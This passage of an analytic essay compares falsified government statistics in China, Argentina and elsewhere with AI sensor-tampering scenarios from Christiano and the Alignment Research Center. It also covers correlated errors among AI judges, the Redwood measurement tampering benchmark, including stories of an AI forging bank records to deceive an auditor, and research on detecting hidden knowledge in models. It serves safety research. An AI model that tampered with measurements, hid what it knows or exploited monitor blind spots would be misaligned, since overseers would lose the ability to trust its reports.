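Fisman and colleagues never observed a firm altering a reading, and satellite estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real fall of a few percent. But a second set of satellite estimates gave the same result, and the difference between ground and satellite readings widened after a city signed a contract. Cities that signed contracts were dirtier to begin with, but their ground and satellite readings had differed little before the signing.

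The successive repairs in China resemble Christiano's 2021 story, in which people keep adding safeguards and AI systems keep finding ways around them. However, the tampering seems to have become much smaller. Before automation, cities underreported PM10 by about a third on average. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the later contracts lowered reported pollution by about 6% in about 13% of cities, or less than 1% nationally. The two figures are for different pollutants, and the second excludes tampering done without a contract, such as spraying water near a station. They still suggest that better measurement can greatly reduce falsification without ending it.

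### Who could have hidden the evidence

| Case | Who controlled the figure | How they altered it | Period | Size of the gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese grain | Party officials at every level | Inflated reports and staged fields | From 1958, with the famine lasting to 1961 | First national figure for 1958 almost 90% too high | Hunger, later official revisions, and census data in the 1980s |
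| Argentine inflation | National government | Probably by changing totals | 2007 to 2015 | 8.38% reported, against 20.14% online | Supermarket websites and private surveys |
| Growth in autocracies | National governments | Unknown | Data from 1992 to 2013 | Growth about 35% too high on average | Satellite images of night lights |
| City air before automation | Local environmental bureaus | Omitted or lowered readings | Until automation in 2012 to 2014 | PM10 too low by about 35% of its later average | The automated readings themselves |
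| Xi'an monitors | District officials and station staff | Cotton in the samplers | February and March 2016 | No reliable estimate | Abnormal readings in the national network |
| City contracts with monitoring firms | Cities and the firms, apparently | Possibly by spraying water | 2016 to 2018 | Pollution 3.3 to 5% too low after a contract | Satellite estimates |

During the Great Leap Forward, officials closed most of the channels that could have exposed their false figures. They couldn't hide the famine from the people who were starving, but they hid its scale from the outside world for about twenty years.

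Argentina's government also closed off many of the ways to check its inflation figures. In February 2011, independent economists received letters threatening large fines and jail if they kept publishing their own figures, and most stopped. Seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish theirs. Cavallo collected his prices remotely, at a university in the United States, where such threats had little effect. The government might still have pressed supermarkets to take prices off their websites, since it already negotiated price controls with them, but that would have inconvenienced shoppers and drawn attention to the inflation it wanted to hide.

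A government could not switch off another country's satellites. It could in principle light up empty land to make its economy appear to grow, but the electricity would cost far more than changing a number in a report.

Local officials in China were less able to protect their false figures because the central government wanted accurate readings and could order automation without their consent. The government they were deceiving was also best placed to detect the falsification. In Argentina and in much of the Great Leap Forward, the national leadership itself had an interest in the false figures, so exposure depended more on evidence it did not control.

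These falsifiers were far weaker than the AI in the worst version of the vault story. Each controlled some records but overlooked others or lacked the means to fake them, so additional sources of evidence could still expose the falsification.

Governments did not always correct falsified figures after they were exposed. Cavallo began publishing daily figures online in March 2008, but Argentina's government kept falsifying its index for another seven years. It raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits his inflation estimates much better than its own.

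### The cases nobody discovered

Historians and economists can study only falsification that somebody discovered. Every known case is therefore one where exposure worked, and that would be true whether it worked 90% of the time or 5%. Argentina and Xi'an show how exposure can happen, but not how often it fails. They may also make falsifiers look clumsier than they usually are, since clumsy ones get caught more easily.

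Studies that test a whole group avoid part of this problem. Greenstone and colleagues did not pick their 74 cities because anyone suspected them, so the finding that 33 had underreported helps show how common the practice was. But their method can only find falsification that ended with automation. A city that blocked its samplers before and after automation would show no jump in reported pollution and would count as honest.

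Every such test also misses gaps below some size. Venezuela's official inflation rate differed from the online rate by about two percentage points, which Cavallo reasonably treated as a good match. A government that took two points off a rate of 29% would have passed his test. A small lie does less harm in any one year, but officials can repeat it for much longer before outsiders notice.

Outside evidence isn't available for everything, either. Satellites can detect haze and light, but not hospital waiting times or the quality of teaching. Even for air pollution, the timing of measurements matters. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American monitors that took readings only once every six days. Satellite data showed that the air was significantly worse on the other days, apparently because some polluters and local governments adjusted to the schedule. Checking the ground readings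 would not have revealed the difference, since each one could be accurate.

Finally, governments can discourage people from producing the evidence at all. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. Their successors had a strong incentive to report more acceptable figures, and a researcher who finds only such figures in an archive may see no reason to investigate.

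## Many institutions in place of one camera

The vault has one camera, while a modern country is observed through police records, hospital files, tax returns, household surveys, newspapers and other countries' satellites. Anyone who wanted to hide a decline would have to make all of these look good at once. Argentina's inflation and Xi'an's air pollution were discovered through records the falsifiers didn't control. But extra records help much less if they are wrong at the same time, and many rely on the same data, the same suppliers and, increasingly, the same few AI models.

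### Five channels and a common cause

Suppose a city has five channels for learning that conditions are getting worse, and each misses a decline 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same decline is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about one in 3,000.

Now add a common cause, meaning a single fault or influence that makes several measurements wrong at once. It might be a ministry that puts pressure on all five channels, or a company that supplies software to them all. Suppose it makes every channel miss the decline in 5% of cases, while each channel still fails 20% of the time overall. If $q$ is the chance that a channel fails when the common cause is absent, then

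$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20,$$

so $q$ is about 0.158. The chance that all five channels miss the decline is $0.05 + 0.95q^5$, or about 5.01%, which is more than 150 times as high as before.

| Number of channels | All miss the decline, if independent | All miss the decline, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

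With the common cause, going from five channels to ten barely lowers the chance that every channel misses a decline. Adding a single channel that the common cause can't affect cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, even if the new channel also misses 20% of declines.

Testing the channels one at a time would not reveal the common cause, because each misses 20% of declines with or without it. To find out how often they fail together, the city would need a set of past declines confirmed by other means.

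The common cause also means people should trust good news less. Suppose conditions get worse in 10% of years, and no channel ever reports a decline that didn't happen. After five good reports from independent channels, the chance of a hidden decline is about 1 in 28,000. With the common cause, it is about 1 in 180. One good report alone would leave it at 1 in 46, so the other four still help, but much less than they would if the channels were independent.

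### What keeps records apart, and what joins them

Rival interests can keep records independent. An opposition party looks for failures a government would like to hide, and an insurer loses money if it bases its prices on an understated burglary figure. Foreign observers, such as the American embassy that measured Beijing's air, are hard for local officials to pressure. People know what food costs from buying it. Physical traces, such as the light cities give off at night, help because they are difficult to fake.

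None of these is completely reliable. Rival parties in a poor region may both want investors to believe its economy is growing, and residents can't see fine particles in the air.

Records that look separate may also draw on the same data. The American payroll company ADP and the government each publish a monthly estimate of private employment. ADP adjusts its series every year to a government count from employers' unemployment insurance filings, and the government adjusts its monthly figure to the same count, so an error in the count would eventually affect both. Many surveys similarly weight their answers to match census totals, so a bad census would distort them all in the same direction.

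Separate records can also be linked by a shared supplier or funder. The six firms that ran China's air monitors each served cities in several provinces, so one dishonest firm could have spoiled readings in many places. A finance ministry that pays for the statistics office, the audit office and the main economic research institute can weaken all three in one budget, and none of them would need to know what had happened to the others.

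### Separate work, similar mistakes

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before AI models became common. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if separately written programs also fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating, and the researchers ran every version on a million random test cases. Many versions failed on the same inputs. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the conclusion that, at least for that problem, a model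 based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

The programmers had no reason to conspire. Many of their shared faults were in particular geometric calculations that the specification required. A society's observers may likewise all miss the same thing because it is hard to see, even if nobody interferes with them.

Separate versions of a program can be useful without being fully independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) measured this benefit for programs written by AI models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of five versions achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independence would have given, but the figure fell below 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

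### Errors that AI models share

Institutions now use language models to read documents, sort complaints and grade the work of other models. If police, hospitals and newspapers all use AI to decide which complaints deserve attention, a mistake the models share could affect all three. Buying models from different companies would prevent this only if those models made different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random mistakes would coincide a third of the time because each question had three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also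 between more accurate models, even from different companies.

The same researchers simulated what this could do to people who apply to many institutions. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen its interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable for the job, so the simulation doesn't show that one in five were rejected by mistake. But if one model rates a citizen's complaint as unimportant, the models at twenty agencies may well do the same.

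Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI auditor may therefore be most lenient toward systems that share its mistakes, which are the errors it is least able to detect.

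How much evidence a panel of such judges provides can be estimated from the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$. A panel of $k$ judges is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

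All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%.

Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs.

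| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8%.

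The three leading models provide the least independent evidence in the table but have the most accurate majority. An institution that wants the fewest mistakes on ordinary cases might reasonably choose them. One that worries about what all the best models miss has more reason to include weaker judges that miss different things. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority.

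### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Some of this similarity may reflect the difficulty of the questions, just as two students who never meet will both fail the hardest questions on an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

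Jo and colleagues can't tell which of two explanations is right. The models may be independent once question difficulty is taken into account. Or they may be so alike that their shared blind spots look like hard questions in the analysis, which infers difficulty from the models' own answers. Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty through disagreement among people, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in his main dataset. But the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

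For someone who relies on the panel, difficulty is a common cause of error just as shared training is, because the judges are wrong together either way. If shared training causes the errors, a model with different training could help, but if the cases are hard for every model, people need another kind of evidence, such as a visit to the hospital.

People have so far kept some independence from the models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This correlation is hard to interpret, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro then tested whether ChatGPT's release had moved forecasts on the website Metaculus closer to the models' forecasts. He found no clear effect, but his test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting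 an effect of the size he estimated. The site's users are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind is less harmful than critics suppose. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where consistency can have benefits. A second measurement is different, because people take it mainly in the hope that it will be right when the first is wrong.

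### When software answers the survey

Surveys of ordinary people are among the best checks on official records, as the victim survey was for the city with misfiled burglaries. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that AI can fake the answers. He built a program that poses as a person in online surveys. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and got through logic puzzles and questions meant to expose software. According to Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025), the study warns that such programs could be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes".

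Fake respondents can distort a survey even when they are a minority of the sample. Suppose 30% of real respondents say their hospital has got worse, and every fake respondent says it hasn't. If fakes make up one-sixth of the sample, the survey will report 25%. Many researchers recruit from the same online panels, so a single operator could distort several surveys that seem to confirm one another.

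Westwood showed what is possible, but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that his paper and two later ones overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which supplies survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of AI chatbots so far. Some of that study's authors also had ties to Prolific, but an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous.

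People already fake survey answers for money. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where they trade advice on getting into surveys and buy one another's worker accounts. Litman found that many suspected bots were people abroad who spoke little English. These respondents mostly want the fee and don't care what the survey finds, so their errors don't necessarily push the result in one direction. Someone with a political or commercial aim could use AI to push the result in the direction they want.

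### Fewer answers and more pressure

Official surveys are less exposed to this kind of fraud because statisticians choose the addresses and interviewers often contact the households. But fewer households now answer. The American unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, whose response rate fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% in 2025. The response rate of Britain's Labour Force Survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its main estimates from the survey for several months. The office still labeled them as statistics in development in 2025.

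A low response rate biases a survey if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose unemployment is 4% among households that answer and 6% among the rest. If 90% answer, the true rate is 4.2%, so the survey is off by 0.2 points. If 68% answer, the true rate is about 4.6%, and the survey is off by about 0.6 points. Statisticians can correct some of this by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less often, but the survey then depends more on the census and other records.

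Agencies have also had less money to fill the gaps. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities and filled in more missing prices with estimates. A government shutdown that autumn halted data collection, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

The bureau has also faced political pressure. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak job growth for July and reduced its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Hours later, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Such revisions are normal because some employers send in their answers late. Slow responses can therefore lead to accusations of fraud even when an agency's staff are doing their job properly.

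The dismissal shows how a common cause of failure could arise, though not that anyone falsified a figure. The same bureau produces the figures for jobs, unemployment and consumer prices, and staff who feared for their positions might hesitate to report bad news in all three. Outsiders could still compare the figures with tax receipts, state records and, as Cavallo did for Argentina, prices on shop websites.

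### An inspector that would gain by telling

Christiano's 2021 story ends with machines taking over every sensor while all the reports stay good. A commenter on the story asked why no AI inspector exposes the plan. The story has huge numbers of competing AI systems, and one that warned people in time could presumably earn a very large reward.

Christiano agreed that this would work if people could understand the evidence. The AI systems wouldn't need to be enemies, because people would train some of them to explain risks. So the scenario requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after an AI has pointed out every catch. The plan might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions between computer systems that nobody can follow. Simulating it or trying it out might take too many resources. It might also involve building new AI systems that people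 can judge only by still more distant forecasts.

Comprehension matters because it affects which warnings an inspector gains from giving. Suppose an inspector earns 100 for a warning that people believe and loses 50 for one that they reject. If people believe 90% of true warnings and 10% of bogus ones, a true warning earns 85 on average and a bogus one loses 35, so the inspector has a reason to look for real dangers.

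If people can't follow the evidence and believe half of all warnings, true or not, the inspector earns 25 for either kind. Inventing a danger then earns as much as finding one and takes less work. If people believe only 20% of warnings, the inspector loses 20 for either kind and does best to keep quiet. These two results resemble the behavior of the auditors in Christiano's story, some of whom always report a problem while others never do.

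Competition between AI systems doesn't solve this by itself. Christiano suggested that many systems might prefer outcomes in which humans are deceived, and would then tend to bring them about. He had no firm view on whether they would coordinate explicitly. Rivals that shared this preference would fail as a check when people needed them.

He also called the incomprehensible evidence one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than he is. He expects events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thinks AI systems would more likely have time to help solve alignment first. The commenter's objection is even stronger for today's institutions. A reporter can explain the gap between 660 emergency calls and 440 recorded burglaries in one sentence, so whoever finds it has a good chance of being believed.

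### Making sensors harder to fool

In a later post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano considers how far people could get by installing many redundant sensors and studying every way to compromise them. He is more hopeful there than the story suggests, and calls it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace.

AI could also help the defenders. People could use other AI systems to design sensors and look for weaknesses, so the attacker would face those systems as well as human inspectors. Many frightening plans require the attacking AI to create an outside agent and hand the tampering over to it. Overseers could watch for that step, even if they couldn't follow what the agent did later.

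Christiano still gives two reasons for distrusting this approach. One is that the AI may have learned to treat whatever ends up in a dataset in some data center as the sensor reading. In that case, a rebellion doesn't have to be invisible while it happens. However many cameras record it, the winners can erase the evidence afterward and fill the dataset with good news.

His other reason is that the most capable AI systems would, in a strong sense, "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could upset that balance. He describes this as a vague unease that careful study of the actual risks might relieve.

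A reader of the post proposed a cryptographic defense for the vault. The diamond would contain a tag with a secret code, and the tag would continually prove through the camera that it was still there. To fool the camera, a thief would have to copy or move the tag between two frames. Christiano replied that cryptography could help a lot against someone who intercepts the camera's signal, perhaps even someone far more capable than people, but he thought the weak point was attaching the tag to the right thing. Xi'an's air monitors had the same weakness. A digital signature on each reading would have stopped officials from editing the numbers, but it would also have certified the readings the instruments took through cotton.

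### A hundred monitors

Treating every oddity as possible tampering, as Christiano's post suggests, becomes difficult as the number of monitors grows, because honest monitors make mistakes too. If each of 100 independent monitors gives a false alarm in 2% of periods, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given period is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

Suppose a real problem occurs in 1% of periods and always sets off an alarm. Learning that some alarm has gone off then raises the probability of a real problem from 1% to only about 1.2%. It is therefore reasonable for people to learn to ignore the alarms, even though each monitor stays silent 98% of the time when nothing is wrong.

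They could instead wait until several monitors agree. Six or more would go off together by chance in only 1.5% of periods. If every real problem sets off at least six, the chance that such an alarm indicates a real problem rises to about 39%. But this rule misses any problem that only one or two monitors can detect. In the city with five independent channels, the chance of missing a decline was 0.032% because people acted on a single bad report. If they wait for three bad reports out of five, that chance rises to 5.8%, which is higher than it was with the common cause.

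A quick second check on each alarm loses less information. If it dismisses 95% of false alarms, at least one false alarm will get through in about 10% of periods instead of 87%. An alarm that gets through deserves serious attention, provided the check rarely dismisses true alarms. The second check also has to rely on different evidence, because an AI model that misread a hospital's records the first time may well misread them again.

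## Who knows the figures are wrong, and what a truthful answer would repair

People can find out that a figure is false by comparing records or by asking someone who already knows. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use the second method for the vault, where a single predictor contains the missing fact. In a society, one person may know that a figure is false and keep quiet, many people may each know a small part of the truth, or nobody may know.

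### Silence, fragments and ignorance

Suppose everyone in the city with the misfiled burglaries answered every question truthfully and without fear. If officers had misfiled the 220 reports on purpose, an inspector could find out by asking them, but if a faulty computer system had done it, no officer would know. A dispatcher would know that 660 people had called, and a records clerk would know that the year's total was 440. Each number might look normal to the person who had it, so somebody would still have to compare the two. And if the city had no instruments for measuring fine particles, the inspector couldn't learn how dirty its air was even from truthful answers.

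In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He argues that people also hide what they know, since sharing it could reveal their real views.

In Kuran's model, each person speaks out only once enough others have. Suppose ten officials all know that a figure is false. One will say so whatever the others do, another will once one colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. Now suppose the official who was waiting for one colleague becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two. Only one official speaks, and the other nine stay silent, although they know as much as before. Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

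Public silence is therefore weak evidence of how many people know. Researchers can learn more by questioning people away from their superiors, as the Gujarat researchers found when they asked about the audits.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered fragments. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, for example. No planning office could collect all of this knowledge, partly because much of it never enters any statistics. Prices convey some of it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users save tin without needing to know why. But a free public hospital has no price that could signal when its care gets worse.

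Some evidence reveals a problem only when someone combines it. Suppose each of 20 hospital wards normally has 10 deaths a month, and worse care raises the expected number to 12. A ward's monthly figure typically varies by about 3 by chance, so its staff would probably notice nothing. Across all 20 wards, expected deaths rise from 200 to 240, while the total typically varies by only about 14. The total would be good reason for alarm even though every ward could truthfully report nothing unusual.

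The vault's predictor has the kind of complete knowledge about one building that Hayek thought no planning office could have about an economy. Getting a truthful answer from it would be like getting the misfiling officers to say what they know. A truthful answer would help less in a society where knowledge is scattered or a measurement is missing.

### An official who reports what superiors will accept

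Suppose a commune official in China in 1958 knows the harvest was 200 tonnes. Neighboring communes have reported about 300, so he reports 290. If the county had weighed the grain, he would have reported 200. His reports depend on what his superiors will accept, much as the human simulator's answers depend on what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Superiors who look only at the reports they have checked can't tell him from an honest official.

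But the official also responds to incentives. If the county protects officials who report bad harvests, he may start telling the truth. Larger rewards for correct answers would not have the same effect on a human simulator, because it already gives the correct answer in every case that people can check.

County officials may also accept a figure they don't believe, because the province wants to hear it. A human simulator trained on sincere judgments would instead give the answer people believe. It would behave more like these officials if its trainers had marked whatever they wanted to hear as correct.

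Finally, the official can tell the truth to his family, a visiting researcher or, decades later, a historian, whereas a human simulator gives everyone the same kind of answer. But the predictor may still contain the missing fact, so researchers can look for it there without relying on the reporter's answers.

### What counts as knowledge in a model

Researchers need some idea of what it means for a model to know a fact before they can look for that fact inside it. Christiano and colleagues list features that together would make a strong case that a model knows something. To illustrate them with Argentina's false inflation rate, suppose a model forecasts the official index and people ask it how fast food prices really rose.

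- The question is about something definite in the world and has one natural meaning.
- The possible answers are far apart, such as 8% and 20%.
- The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand, such as price tags.
- The model understands how people talk about prices, and would answer correctly whenever they could check.
- The fact matters to the model's task, so its best forecast would change if the fact were different.
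- Some quantity inside the model reliably tracks the fact, and the model forecasts better because of it.
- In this particular case, that quantity makes the forecast fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the other answer was true.

Christiano and colleagues use this list of features to judge whether a proposed method's failure is clear-cut. It is clear-cut if a model has every feature and still gives the wrong answer. They don't claim that knowledge requires all of the features, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary model.

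A model may contain the answer to one question about the figures but not to another. Cavallo could closely match Argentina's official index by taking a third of the online inflation rate, so a model that did the same would forecast the index well. This model would contain the real rise in food prices, and a truthful reporter could reveal it. But the model would not represent who had changed the totals, or how. A model that only extended past official figures would contain none of this information.

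The vault's predictor has to track tampering because it forecasts the effects of many different actions, but a model that forecasts official statistics may need to learn only the usual pattern of falsification. If officials have always falsified a figure in the same way, the model can treat the false version as normal, so the argument that a good forecaster must know about the tampering is much weaker.

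### A predictor that cannot tell the difference

Even a predictor that forecasts the effects of tampering perfectly might contain nothing that distinguishes a real diamond from a fake picture of one. Christiano illustrates this with a test for prime numbers in the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms.

To apply the Fermat test to a number $n$, pick a smaller number $a$, raise it to the power $n$, and divide by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$:

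$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

For $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime. But some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$.

The number 561 passes because each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, is one more than a divisor of 560. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, $a^{560}$ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three factors that doesn't divide $a$, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If a factor does divide $a$, both remainders are zero. So $a^{561} - a$ is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

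Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, but the result doesn't show which reason applies. This rarely matters for numbers picked at random, since Carmichael numbers are rare. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers. It can matter in a search, though. If someone asks a computer for a three-digit number that passes the test for every $a$ and is divisible by 11, the only answer is 561, a Carmichael number.

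Christiano worries that a predictor might forecast smiling faces on camera in the same way. Its forecasts would be right whether people were happy or someone had tampered with the sensors, but nothing in its computation would distinguish the two cases. If tampering produced the other results a planner was looking for more often than honest plans did, the planner would tend to choose tampering. No reporter could reveal the tampering, however well people had trained it to be honest, because a reporter can only report distinctions that the predictor makes.

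The Rabin-Miller test is a better test for primes because it also checks smaller powers. For 561 and $a = 2$, the power $2^{280}$ leaves a remainder of 1, while $2^{140}$ leaves 67. This means 67 squared also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found better tests in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. A training process might similarly produce a predictor without producing any way to tell whether the good readings it predicts are real or come from tampering.

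He knew of no actual case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. Still, he put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. He also found it very strange to imagine an AI that skillfully takes control from people without knowing it is doing so. He suggested monitoring how hard it is for a model to answer honest questions about the world, so that people notice if it becomes harder.

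### The measurement tampering benchmark

In 2023, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether knowledge inside a model could reveal tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contains four datasets, including a version of the vault scenario written as a computer program. In each, a model learns to predict several measurements from a text. Researchers then try to turn the model into a detector that separates real successes from cases in which every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. They know the measurements are correct in a set of trusted examples, but the detector isn't given the correct answers for the harder ones.

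| Dataset | What the detector must find out | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
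| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text shows three signs of those edits | The best technique beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained with the correct answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques came to this ceiling on the diamond dataset. According to one passage, none came close, but according to another, four did.

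The stories most closely resemble a society's audits. In one, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and instead forges the bank's website, invents transaction records and sends the auditor a deceptive email. GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the dataset tests agreement with GPT-4's judgment of a story, not with real events.

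On most of the datasets, the best technique used failed tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures disagree. The technique trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate trusted examples from those in which the measurements disagree. The probe sometimes also detected cases in which tampering had made all the measurements agree. A statistics office could likewise learn from clumsy falsifiers by studying records that don't match. This works only if successful falsification resembles failed attempts in some respect.

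Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. They expected their simple techniques to fail badly in some important cases. In the comments on their LessWrong post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a later reviewer regretted that the paper had only two citations at the time and doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The same doubt applies to much of what governments do, since it is hard to measure something like a child's education in three independent ways.

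### Later attempts to find what a model knows

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made progress on parts of the problem, mostly with different tests from the one the Alignment Research Center had suggested, which was to study behavior that can have two causes. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because the model portrays the character as ignorant.

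Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a similar setup in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They then trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names and tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on much harder questions.

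Each detector's score is the probability that it rated a random faulty case as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method averaged 0.94 on one model, Mistral 7B, but 0.79 on the other, Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Results were worse than in an earlier version of the test, in which every normal prompt contained the name Alice and detectors could succeed by detecting the name.

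Even a detector that scores 0.94 can be wrong about most of the reports it flags when few reports are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for true and false reports. If it flags 5% of the true reports, it will raise 495 false alarms and catch about 69 of the false reports, so only about one flag in eight will be right. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that scores 0.79 would catch about 31, and about one flag in 17 would be right. The detectors in the study also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so running several of them might help less than hoped.

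In the trusted examples, the camera always shows correctly whether the diamond is there. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this difficulty in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* with a method that learns several concepts that fit the trusted examples but disagree on other cases. They tested it on the measurement tampering benchmark, among other tasks. Ideally, one concept would be "the diamond is there" and another "the camera shows a diamond", though people would still need a way to tell which was which.

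A model that hides something it knows is closer to the silent official. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Another AI system, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The most effective method was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they knew there was something to find and could check the auditor's guesses, but a real auditor usually has neither advantage.

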